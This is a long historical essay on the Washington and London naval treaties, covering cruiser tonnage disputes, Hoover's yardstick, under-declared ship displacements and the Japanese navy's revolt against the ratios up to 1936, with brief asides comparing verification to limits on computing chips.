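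The treaty was probably not the only reason navies built larger cruisers with heavier guns. Britain had ended the war with the *Hawkins* class, cruisers of about 9,800 tons with 7.5-inch guns, which U.S. Naval Institute (1939) describes as a forecast of post-war cruisers. Battleships already carried 6-inch guns as secondary armament, so cruisers were likely to get something heavier anyway. That explains the bigger guns, but hardly explains why five navies all settled on 10,000 tons.

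By the 1927 conference, according to Braisted, the British Empire was building thirteen of these "treaty cruisers" and Japan was building or planning eight. Congress had authorised eight in 1924, but American yards had started only two. The table counts all cruisers with 8-inch guns that each power had begun by the end of 1929, including some smaller ones.

| Power | 8-inch cruisers begun | Designed for about 10,000 tons |
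|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 13 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 |
| United States | 8 | 8 |
| France | 6 | 6 |
| Italy | 4 | 4 |

Japan had accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in battleships, but it had begun one and a half times as many large cruisers as the United States. Congress responded in February 1929 by authorising fifteen more large cruisers, which would bring the American total to twenty-three.

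The ships were not especially good, because designers could not fit 8-inch guns, high speed and thick armour into 10,000 tons and usually sacrificed armour. British critics called Britain's "tin-clads". In 1930 Captain Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, told his country's delegation in London that the treaty cruiser was "an artificial type" that violated good design.

### Rebuilding battleships and converting hulls

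The treaty also let navies improve the battleships they kept. They could add up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines, by thickening its decks or adding bulges along the hull to absorb a torpedo's explosion. This weight was in addition to the tonnages in the treaty's lists. If every ship had received the full amount, the United States would have added 54,000 tons to its eighteen ships, Britain 60,000 to its twenty and Japan 30,000 to its ten. The American addition alone would have weighed as much as one and a half new battleships, but the three additions together would have left the ratio between the fleets almost unchanged.

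For most of the powers, the rules forbade changes to side armour and to the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. They did not mention elevation, the maximum angle to which a gun can be raised, which affects how far it can fire. American officers believed British guns could outrange theirs, so they wanted to increase the elevation of the guns on some of their ships. Britain objected, and the argument became so bitter that in 1925 the General Board opposed any discussion of further limits on modernisation.

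The treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage, but the caps were so far above what the powers had that they hardly restricted building for several years. Each carrier was limited to 27,000 tons, but Article IX, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, let each navy have two of up to 33,000 tons and convert them from hulls it would otherwise have to scrap.

The United States converted two of the battlecruisers that Harding had hoped to keep into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, which replaced a hull wrecked by the 1923 earthquake. France converted one of its suspended battleships into the *Béarn*. The exception was worth less to the smaller navies. Two carriers of 33,000 tons each took up less than half of the American allowance, but would have taken up four-fifths of Japan's and exceeded that of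 France or Italy.

Carriers of 10,000 tons or less also did not count towards the treaty's ceiling, because its definition of a carrier covered only larger ships. In 1929 Japan began building such a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. The London treaty closed this gap the next year.

The political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, as Ernest May recounts in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* fit his argument, since without the treaty they would have been battlecruisers or scrap. The case of submarines is less clear, because France had wanted them before the conference for its own reasons.

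### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the limits to auxiliary ships. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927. Hugh Gibson, the American diplomat who presided, proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio to every class. The United States and Britain would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers and Japan 150,000 to 180,000, according to Papers Past's *Britain, Japan and U.S. Plan Naval Cuts*.

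The American navy wanted most of its tonnage in large cruisers. It had few overseas bases, so its ships had to carry fuel for long voyages, and the General Board considered the 10,000-ton cruiser second in importance only to the battleship. Britain also had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers as the United States, and the 1922 treaty let owners strengthen their decks in peacetime to carry 6-inch guns. A cruiser with 8-inch guns could deal with these ships better than one with 6-inch guns.

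Britain cared more about the number of cruisers, since it wanted at least seventy for its trade routes. It proposed a strict limit on the number of 10,000-ton ships and a new, smaller type with 6-inch guns for nearly all the rest. The smaller ships would displace 7,500 tons, which Britain later cut to 6,000. The government estimated in a table in Hansard (1927) that a 7,500-ton cruiser would cost about £730,000 less to build than a 10,000-ton one.

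The totals below show why these aims were hard to combine. They are what Britain would have had if it had kept its thirteen treaty cruisers and built the other fifty-seven to the new design, not counting the older ships it still had.

| Fleet | Total tons |
|---|---|
| 30 American cruisers of 10,000 tons | 300,000 |
| 70 British cruisers, 57 of them of 7,500 tons | 557,500 |
| 70 British cruisers, 57 of them of 6,000 tons | 472,000 |

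Under the American limit of 300,000 tons, seventy British cruisers would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. With a limit of 472,000 tons for each country, the United States could have built forty-seven of the largest cruisers against Britain's thirteen. Britain therefore could not accept a high total without a separate limit on large cruisers, but the Americans refused to divide the cruiser class.

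The British and Americans both gave some ground. Braisted reports that the Americans went up to 400,000 tons, while Time reported near the end of the talks that the two delegations had accepted 450,000 as a basis. They still disagreed about how much of that tonnage could go into ships with 8-inch guns. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's leading expert on arms limitation, expected to build twenty-five such ships. Japan wanted a much lower total than Britain and opposed repeating the 5:5:3 ratio, but its objections hardly mattered once the British and Americans were deadlocked.

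Battleships made matters worse. The British disclosed that their battle fleet came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's standard, which gave a higher figure than their own navy's measure. By that count, the ratio of British, American and Japanese battleship tonnage was closer to 6:5:3 than 5:5:3. Britain also suggested reducing the size of future battleships to 30,000 tons, but the Americans would not discuss it. Jones thought the reduction would prolong Britain's lead, since Britain had already built two new ships of the larger size.

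Poor preparation was a major reason the Geneva conference failed. Jones had visited London twice in 1926, and British leaders assured him that they accepted equality with the United States, but they did not say how many cruisers they wanted each side to have. He wrote that he was "entirely outraged" when he heard the figure at Geneva. The conference later caused a scandal because American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that a State Department inquiry found he had little influence on the delegates. The disagreement over cruisers would have been enough to make the conference fail without him.

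### Hoover's yardstick

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and tried another approach. If a small cruiser was worth less than a large one, Britain could have more tonnage and the two navies could still be equal in fighting strength. In April, Gibson proposed a "yardstick" for calculating the difference and told a British diplomat that the formula was "ready in the President's safe". *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) shows that no such formula existed.

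The Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, supplied the principles that July. In a message to Charles Dawes, his ambassador in London, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), he named displacement, guns and age as the elements to measure. He left out armour and speed, and did not expect "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram later that month, also printed by the State Department, he suggested taking a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard, discounting other cruisers from it, and giving every cruiser a life of twenty years.

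The governments never agreed on the discounts, but Braisted gives the American navy's working values. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the age of twenty. The General Board said 50 per cent. A simple reconstruction is:

Value = displacement × gun factor × age factor

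If a cruiser is worth a fraction *r* of its original value at age twenty, its age factor at age *t* is 1 − (1 − *r*) × *t* ÷ 20. This assumes a steady decline, whereas Jones thought cruisers lost value faster towards the end.

An American *Omaha*-class cruiser compared with a new treaty cruiser in 1936 would be about twelve years old, displace 7,050 tons and carry 6-inch guns.

| | Jones's age value | General Board's age value |
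|---|---|---|
| Gun factor | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Age factor | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| *Omaha*-class cruiser | 5,144 | 4,738 |
| New treaty cruiser | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| *Omaha*s equal to one treaty cruiser | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Most of the discount came from size and age. The gun factor, which the two countries had quarrelled over at Geneva, took off only 4 per cent.

By September the British Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had come down to fifty cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, fifteen of them with 8-inch guns. The General Board wanted the same tonnage, made up of twenty-one large cruisers, the ten *Omaha*s and eight new small ones. Hoover summoned the admirals to the White House on 11 September and made them apply a yardstick formula to their own proposal. Adjusting for age reduced the eight new cruisers to five, and adjusting for guns as well reduced them to four. The admirals protested that they did not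 accept the formula as a measure of equality, but they eventually settled on five new cruisers, for a total of 315,000 tons.

Jones's gun value would not have saved a whole ship. The American fleet had six more large cruisers than the British, totalling 60,000 tons. A 4 per cent bonus on that tonnage is 2,400 tons, about a third of a small cruiser. To save a whole one, the Board would have needed a value closer to 0.9. It may have rounded up, but it had already warned that such values were subjective.

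The two governments also had reasons to prefer different values. The more a large cruiser counted for, the less total tonnage the United States could claim. American admirals therefore gave large cruisers only a small premium in the formula, even though they argued that these ships were indispensable. MacDonald, who wanted to limit large cruisers, thought each was worth 2.5 to 4.5 small ones. Under the reconstructed formula, a new treaty cruiser was worth only 1.7 new 6,000-ton cruisers. Gibson had told the British in June that the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". Neither side could easily test the other's reasoning, because the Americans kept their values secret from the British.

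The last disagreement was over the number of large cruisers, which no exchange of tonnage could settle. The United States wanted twenty-one, and MacDonald would accept eighteen. He worried that Japan would probably ask for 70 per cent of the American number. Seventy per cent of the twenty-three cruisers Congress had approved was sixteen, one more than Britain's fifteen, while 70 per cent of eighteen was about thirteen. Dawes said in November that the remaining gap was only 30,000 tons out of 2,400,000, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). This was the tonnage of the three disputed cruisers, which the governments left to the London conference of 1930.

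### Reported tonnage and real tonnage

All these calculations relied on each navy's own figures. The 1922 treaty required each power to report the dates it authorised, began and completed a new capital ship or carrier, and the ship's standard displacement, length, breadth and draught (the depth of hull below the water). It gave nobody the right to inspect a ship. It also did not require these reports for a power's own cruisers, although a power building a cruiser for a country outside the treaty had to report it.

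The dimensions allowed a rough check. A ton of seawater fills 35 cubic feet, and a cruiser's underwater hull fills roughly half of a box of the same length, breadth and draught. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide with a draught of 18 feet therefore displaces:

600 × 65 × 18 × 0.5 ÷ 35 ≈ 10,000 tons

Each extra foot of draught adds nearly 800 tons, so a navy could hide 1,500 tons by understating the draught by two feet. A foreign naval attaché could judge a ship's length from the quayside but could not easily check her draught in the treaty's standard condition, because a ship in service carried an unknown amount of fuel. An outside observer would have even less evidence about chips in a closed building.

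Italy and Japan both built ships much heavier than they declared. The actual tonnages below are rounded, and naval histories differ on them by a few hundred tons.

| Class | Completed | Declared tons | Actual tons, about | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* cruisers (Japan) | 1928–29 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| *Zara* cruisers (Italy) | 1931–32 | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| *Takao* cruisers (Japan) | 1932 | 9,850 | 11,400 | 16% |
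| *Mogami* cruisers (Japan) | from 1935 | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |
| *Littorio* battleships (Italy) | from 1940 | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |

The *Littorio*s entered service after the treaty had expired, but Italy began the first two in 1934, when the 35,000-ton limit still applied.

Some of the excess may have been accidental. Designers estimated weights in advance and could miss by hundreds of tons. The first American treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons too light. The *Mogami*'s excess is harder to excuse, because Japan designed the ship at about 9,500 tons but declared 8,500. The United States stretched the rules more openly, listing the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, although they displaced about 36,000, and claiming the difference under the 3,000-ton allowance for modernising existing ships.

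Legal building upset the naval balance more than falsely declared tonnage did. Japan's eight *Myōkō* and *Takao* cruisers were together about 10,000 tons overweight, equal to one additional cruiser, while the lack of a cap on total cruiser tonnage had let Japan begin twelve. The extra weight still mattered in a fight between individual ships. Italy used it to give the *Zara* class much thicker armour than most treaty cruisers had.

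In August 1936, four months before the treaty expired, a petrol explosion damaged the Italian *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia*. She went into dock for repairs at Gibraltar, where the British could see that she was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

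## The London treaty of 1930 and the revolt in the Japanese navy

The London treaty of April 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the 1922 treaty had left uncapped. It allowed Japan 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in those ships, just short of the 70 per cent that the Japanese navy's rule required. The chief of the Naval General Staff still fought the treaty, and in November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through.

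### Grievances after Washington

Katō Kanji, who lost the argument over the 60 per cent ratio in 1921, opposed it because the naval staff had calculated that Japan needed 70 per cent to defeat an American attack. He also believed that Japan, as a sovereign country, had a right to a fleet as large as anyone's. Asada, whose chapter for Goldstein and Maurer draws on Japanese naval records, explains that Katō Kanji therefore saw accepting 70 per cent as the largest concession Japan could make.

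He regarded the American plan as an "unequal treaty". The phrase recalled the agreements of the 1850s and 1860s, under which Western governments had limited Japan's tariffs and used their own courts to try their citizens in Japan. Japan did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911. To an officer who saw the ratios this way, 5:5:3.5 would have ranked Japan below Britain and the United States just as 5:5:3 did.

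At Washington, Katō Kanji had Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa draft a dissent and ordered the telegraph officer to send it to the Naval General Staff without the chief delegate's knowledge, but it changed nothing. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, according to a later Japanese account that Asada cites, Katō Kanji shouted through tears that "war with America starts now".

Other officers had a more practical grievance, because a smaller fleet needed fewer of them. The navy cut its personnel sharply, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one.

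Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and wanted to make the settlement last. He hoped to allow civilians to serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff under the ministry's control. Katō Kanji, by then the staff's vice-chief, opposed both ideas. In February 1923 the army and navy staffs revised the national defence policy, consulting the prime minister only after agreeing on it themselves. The new policy named the United States as the main enemy for both services and described a clash as inevitable "sooner or later". Katō Tomosaburō, who was seriously ill and died that August, consented reluctantly.

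The American immigration law of 1924 also deeply offended the Japanese. It barred immigrants who could not become American citizens, which in practice excluded the Japanese. The ban kept out very few people, since the quota formula that Congress applied to European countries would have admitted fewer than 250 Japanese a year. Hughes had warned Congress that the law would largely undo the work of the Washington conference.

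It is hard to tell how much the law affected the navy. The 1923 defence policy had already listed discrimination against Japanese immigrants as a source of conflict, and Katō Kanji's faction was forming before Congress passed the law. The law probably did more harm to the Japanese civilians who had argued that cooperation with the United States would earn Japan respect.

The fleet tried to make up for its smaller size with harder training. Katō Kanji took command in December 1926 and ordered risky night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, a double collision between warships caused 120 casualties. Katō told his commanders that they had to do even more of these drills, and said the navy had put all its energy into them since accepting the ratio.

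### The Treaty faction and the Fleet faction

According to Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993), the opposition was strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry, which handled budgets and dealt with the cabinet, pursued arms limitation. Supporters of the treaties became known as the Treaty faction and opponents as the Fleet faction. According to the Japan Society's review of Asada's book, the fight between the two offices began with Katō Tomosaburō's death, and Asada considered Katō the navy's last effective leader.

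By 1930 Vice-Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin and his colleague Hori Teikichi, who led the Treaty faction in the ministry, had held no important post in the fleet, while Katō Kanji and Suetsugu had held none in the ministry.

The factions disagreed more about what to do if Japan could not get 70 per cent than about the figure itself. In 1928 a navy committee dominated by supporters of limitation called the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it held two much richer countries to a fixed ratio. The committee also called 70 per cent in auxiliary ships "absolutely necessary" and wanted no bargaining over it.

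At the Geneva conference in 1927, Japan's delegates worked out a provisional compromise with the British that came close to the ratio Japan wanted. It gave Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, which the delegates calculated as 68.7 per cent overall. Ōsumi Mineo, the vice-minister in Tokyo and an ally of Katō Kanji, told them to withdraw it. The conference failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers, and its failure hid the disagreement between the delegates and Tokyo for three years.

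### The terms agreed in London

The totals below are the ceilings for completed ships at the end of 1936, taken from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy did not accept this part of the treaty.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
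| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers (smaller guns) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| **Total** | **526,200** | **541,700** | **367,050** | **69.8%** |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent, which is less than one large destroyer.

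The American and British delegates had first settled their dispute over cruisers. They agreed on 3 February that Hoover's yardstick was impossible, and the next day the Americans voted to accept eighteen heavy cruisers instead of twenty-one. Fanning reports a general fear that if the Americans kept the higher figure, Japan would want more cruisers, and then Australia and New Zealand would too.

Admiral William Pratt, the Americans' chief technical adviser, made the decision easier by supporting cruisers with 6-inch guns. Most American naval officers disagreed, partly because they and Pratt had different guns in mind. The General Board judged the 6-inch gun by the older model on the *Omaha* class, while Pratt was thinking of a new one that fired faster.

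The treaty also let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The delegates seem to have worked this figure out from tonnage totals they had already chosen. Fifteen heavy cruisers and the American light-cruiser allowance came to 293,500 tons, 45,500 less than Britain's cruiser total of 339,000, and a third of that gap is 15,166 tons. The exchange made a ton of heavy cruiser worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser, although Jones had rated a 6-inch gun at 96 per cent of an 8-inch one.

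Several smaller rules filled gaps in the 1922 treaty. Each power had to report the size and guns of every cruiser, destroyer and submarine within a month of starting it and again within a month of finishing it, but gained no right to inspect the others' ships. A navy could move some tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving class. Most submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt from the limits, and Japan and Italy soon designed torpedo boats to stay within that size.

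### The American delay

Heavy cruisers were the hardest issue to settle with Japan. Senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, worked out a compromise in informal talks. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers, which kept the 60 per cent ratio, but would finish the last three late.

| Earliest year | American heavy cruisers complete | Tons | Japan's 108,400 tons as a share |
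|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60.2% |

Asada describes this as an American promise to complete none of the three while the treaty lasted. The actual concession was slightly smaller, since the treaty allowed the sixteenth to enter service in 1936, the treaty's last year. Japan would still have more than 70 per cent until then, and its share would fall to 60 per cent only after the treaty expired.

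The parties also agreed to meet again in 1935 to negotiate a new treaty, and agreed that this one would not prejudice anyone's position there. Japan could therefore say it had accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers only on paper, while the Americans had a signed treaty that set the ratio at 60 per cent.

### Battleships and the escalator clause

At London the United States, Britain and Japan, which could have started replacing their battleships in 1931, agreed to wait until after 1936. The Americans had wanted to build one new battleship to balance the two that Britain completed after 1922, but they dropped the demand to get an agreement.

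The same three powers also retired nine old capital ships early. The tonnages below use the 1922 treaty's figures for each ship.

| Power | Ships before | Ships given up | Ships left | Tons left | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 3 | 15 | 456,200 | 100% |
| Britain | 20 | 5 | 15 | 430,450 | 94.4% |
| Japan | 10 | 1 | 9 | 273,820 | 60.0% |

The three battle fleets now matched the 5:5:3 ratio exactly in number of ships, eight years after the powers had agreed to it. Japan's share of the American tonnage rose from 57.3 to 60.0 per cent. Britain's apparent shortfall comes mostly from how its navy had measured its older ships.

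Each power could keep one of its discarded ships for training if it removed part of the armour and left only enough boilers for 18 knots. Japan kept the battlecruiser *Hiei* and rebuilt her as a fighting ship later in the decade, so this form of disarmament was easier to reverse than scrapping.

France and Italy could still build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked, which worried Britain. Article 21, the escalator clause, therefore allowed any of the three parties to raise its own limit if it believed that new warship construction by a country outside these limits threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, but did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same class.

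If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers, a tenth of its allowance, because of French submarines, the United States could have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. The clause thus preserved the ratio among the three but allowed the ceiling to rise, and it could let the United States and Japan build more ships because of a naval rivalry in Europe. A compute cap that left out a country with many chips would need a similar rule.

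### Why 69.75 per cent was not enough

The Japanese cabinet had sent its delegates to London with three demands: 70 per cent overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* dates the decision to 26 November 1929. Japan got the first demand almost in full but neither of the others. It fell 17,600 tons short in heavy cruisers, or nearly two ships, and 25,300 tons short in submarines, a shortfall of about a third.

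Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, put his objections to Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi on 19 March. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a Tokyo newspaper's account of the meeting. According to this account, Katō conceded that the two sides virtually agreed on the overall ratio, but he objected to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and complained that Japan could not build new submarines before 1936. He said Japan had already given up equality, so the next concession should come from the United States. He also suggested a political treaty on the Pacific that would cover relations with America over China.

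He sounds more open to a bargain in the newspaper than in Asada's sources. In Asada's account of the meeting, he talked for more than an hour and was "absolutely opposed" to the compromise.

His objection about submarines had some force. The naval staff wanted them to attack the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, a plan Suetsugu had worked out while commanding a submarine squadron. They would not be fighting American submarines, so parity with the United States did not help Japan. The plan depended on how many submarines Japan could send out, and the limit of 52,700 tons meant a smaller force than it already had or was building.

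Equality in submarines also raised Japan's overall percentage of American tonnage. Excluding submarines, Japan had 314,350 tons to the Americans' 473,500, or 66.4 per cent. Katō Kanji compared the offer to a pie crust "without filling". The final treaty partly addressed his objection by letting Japan start 19,200 tons of replacement submarines early, though it could complete only 12,000 tons of them by the end of 1936.

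The staff had a weaker case on heavy cruisers, because Japan would have more than 70 per cent in that class through 1935 and could reopen the question that year. A staff study of 1929 argued that heavy cruisers could cross the ocean so easily that they would link America's scattered island bases and make the Pacific "an American lake", but the staff's real fear was accepting 60 per cent a second time.

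Katō Kanji had a better argument about fairness. He said Japan's existing strength was 74 per cent of the American total in auxiliary ships and over 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. Hughes's rule in 1921 was that shares should follow existing fleets, and by that rule Japan deserved more than 70 per cent in 1930. The Americans claimed eighteen heavy cruisers but had begun only eight, and Japan had to stop at the twelve it had already built or begun while the United States caught up.

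The Americans were relying instead on their capacity to build ships. Jones had told the Japanese at Geneva that if they refused the ratio, the United States would get it through a naval race. The threat was crude, but the Treaty faction thought he was right about the race. Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led the Japanese delegation in London, believed Japan could not afford a race and was prepared to accept 65 or 67 per cent.

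A few more ships would probably not have won Katō Kanji over. By then he had concluded that even 70 per cent was not enough, and in February he had written that the real issue was "our national prestige and credibility". The United States could have met the demand for two more cruisers, but no ratio below 10:10 would have satisfied his claim to equality.

### How the government overruled the naval staff

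The delegation in London was as divided as the navy. Wakatsuki had promised his naval advisers to consult them before accepting anything from Reed and Matsudaira's talks. The compromise the two men reached on 13 March completely surprised the advisers. The next day all the delegates signed a telegram that in effect asked Tokyo to accept it. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister and a delegate, signed reluctantly.

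Wakatsuki had been sending his most secret messages in Matsudaira's embassy code to keep them from the naval members. The navy's codebreakers read them anyway, and its officers were furious. Even some who were not followers of Katō Kanji lost their tempers. Historians often count Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, among the moderates, but he threatened to hit a finance ministry official for talking about the cost. In Tokyo, Yamanashi and Hori did not much like the terms either, but thought the government had to settle.

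On 26 March two contradictory telegrams arrived from London. Wakatsuki urged acceptance, while Takarabe withdrew his earlier support and advised holding out even if the conference collapsed. When Hamaguchi saw Emperor Hirohito the next day, the Emperor told him to make every effort to conclude the treaty quickly. Hamaguchi did not waver after that.

On 1 April Hamaguchi explained his decision to the senior admirals. Katō Kanji said he could not agree from the standpoint of naval operations, but he did not try to stop the cabinet from meeting. This may be why, as the National Diet Library records, people at one point thought he had accepted the compromise. The cabinet approved the compromise and cabled its instructions the same day.

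Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff, had asked to see the Emperor before the cabinet decided. Suzuki Kantarō, the Grand Chamberlain, managed access to the throne and put him off until 2 April, by which time the cabinet's instructions had gone to the delegates. Suzuki was an admiral and had been Katō's predecessor as chief of the Naval General Staff. Opponents of the treaty accused the court of keeping the Emperor's naval adviser away from him. The delegates signed the treaty in London on 22 April.

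### The quarrel over the supreme command

Opponents now argued that the government had broken the constitution. Article 11 of the 1889 constitution gave the Emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on it without going through the cabinet. Article 12 gave him the power to fix the size of the forces in peacetime, but did not say whether his ministers or his chiefs of staff should advise him on this.

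Hamaguchi's supporters held that the size of the navy was a matter for ministers, since it depended on foreign policy and money. Hori, who ran the ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, agreed. The naval staff replied that nobody could command a fleet without a say in how large it was. Both positions were plausible, but the staff's would have given its chief a veto over any arms treaty.

The dispute moved from the navy into party politics in late April, when the Diet, Japan's parliament, met. The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, had lost an election badly in February. Its leaders, Inukai Tsuyoshi and Hatoyama Ichirō, accused Hamaguchi of usurping the supreme command, and nationalist societies made the same charge. Hamaguchi had a large majority and the support of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the Emperor on choosing prime ministers.

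Both sides in the navy lost officers. In June Katō Kanji took his resignation straight to the Emperor, and Yamanashi and Suetsugu lost their posts at about that time. The treaty then went to the Privy Council, which had to advise the Emperor before he could ratify it. The council's leaders were hostile and questioned Takarabe closely about the supreme command, but Hamaguchi refused to give way and the council approved the treaty. Japan ratified it on 2 October. Takarabe resigned the next day and was succeeded by Abo Kiyokazu, who had opposed the compromise as a naval adviser in London.

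On 14 November Sagoya Tomeo, a young member of a nationalist society, shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. Hamaguchi never recovered. He gave up office in April 1931 and died that August.

### What the anger was about

The officers' anger over the ratio was real and much older than the constitutional argument. It also extended beyond the Fleet faction, as Yamamoto's behaviour in London shows. But the navy could not have caused a national crisis over 17,600 tons of cruisers. Few people outside the navy cared whether the ratio was 60 or 70 per cent in one class of ship, whereas many would respond to a charge that politicians had defied the Emperor.

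The Seiyūkai's opposition to the treaty had little to do with the ratio. The party was in office in 1921, when Japan accepted 60 per cent in battleships, yet in 1930 it attacked a government that had obtained almost 70 per cent in other ships. The critics' charge that the government had infringed the Emperor's authority was also awkward, because the Emperor had wanted the treaty.

Economic trouble made the government easier to attack. Hamaguchi had returned Japan to the gold standard in January 1930, as the world depression was beginning, and had cut spending while prices collapsed. Sagoya blamed him for the hardship as well as for the treaty. A better ratio might have quieted some admirals, but it would not have eased the depression or ended the Seiyūkai's opposition.

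Saitō Makoto, who had led the Japanese delegation at Geneva and became prime minister in 1932, traced the navy's troubles to Katō Kanji's hostility to what Katō Tomosaburō had done at Washington. His explanation fits the navy well but leaves out the politicians who found that hostility useful.

The naval opposition outlasted the constitutional dispute because the Fleet faction had got it written into formal advice to the Emperor. In that advice, given on 23 July 1930, the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers, stated that the navy opposed continuing the treaty beyond 1936. The Emperor had tried to get an assurance that the navy's policy would not bind Japan at the conference due in 1935.

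## Japan's withdrawal and the end of the ratios, 1931–1936

Between 1932 and 1934, most of the Japanese admirals who had defended the ratios lost their posts. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference that was supposed to negotiate a replacement.

### Manchuria and the removal of the Treaty faction

In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this and could not stop it. The occupation broke the Nine-Power Treaty, also signed at the Washington conference, in which Japan and eight other countries had promised to respect China's territory. The League of Nations condemned Japan, which announced in March 1933 that it would leave.

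American diplomats hoped that the Japanese navy would restrain the army. In a 1933 telegram printed by the State Department, the American delegates at the Geneva disarmament talks wondered whether to help keep Japan involved to support men they considered reasonable, such as Ambassador Matsudaira and Admiral Nagano Osami. They expected these men to regain influence "as the pendulum swings back". In 1936, Nagano led the Japanese delegation out of the London conference.

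The navy was moving the other way. In February 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, a member of the imperial family who sympathised with the Fleet faction, became chief of the Naval General Staff, and ministers found it awkward to contradict a prince. In 1933 the staff won a larger say over the size of the fleet, the question behind the crisis of 1930. During 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, who had blocked the compromise at Geneva in 1927, forced most of the Treaty faction's leaders into retirement, including Yamanashi and Hori.

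Politicians also had reason to be afraid. In May 1932 young naval officers shot the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had himself attacked the London treaty in 1930.

### America builds up to its limits

Until 1933 the United States stayed well below its treaty limits. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president that March, spent $238 million of public-works money on thirty-two warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised about a hundred more, enough to bring the navy up to treaty strength.

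All these ships were within the ratios, but they weakened Japan's position. Japan had built close to its limits while the United States had not, so Japan's tonnage was higher relative to American tonnage than the treaties allowed for. That advantage would disappear if both navies built up to their limits. Grew (1934) wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had based its naval policy on the premise that the Americans would never build up to treaty strength. A Japanese spokesman, quoted in Papers Past in January 1936, said the American building was "causing uneasiness in Japan".

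### The common upper limit

British, American and Japanese delegates met in London from October to December 1934 to prepare for the next naval conference. Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who spoke for the Japanese navy, told reporters on arrival that Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a system of equal rights. Under that system, each country would have enough ships to defend itself, whatever the length of its coastline or sea routes, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL PARLEYS*.

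The proposal became known as the common upper limit, an equal ceiling on total tonnage for every power. Ōsumi told the journalist Gareth Jones (1935) that he wanted the ceiling to be as low as possible and the most offensive types of ship to be abolished or deeply cut. Saitō Hiroshi, Japan's ambassador in Washington, said Japan would discard half its navy under such a limit (Papers Past's *JAPAN TO ACT*).

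The table applies three possible limits to the battleship ceilings of 1922.

| Common limit (tons) | United States and Britain, each | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 525,000 | No change | May build 210,000 more |
| 315,000 | Give up 210,000 (40%) | No change |
| 157,500 | Give up 367,500 (70%) | Gives up 157,500 (50%) |

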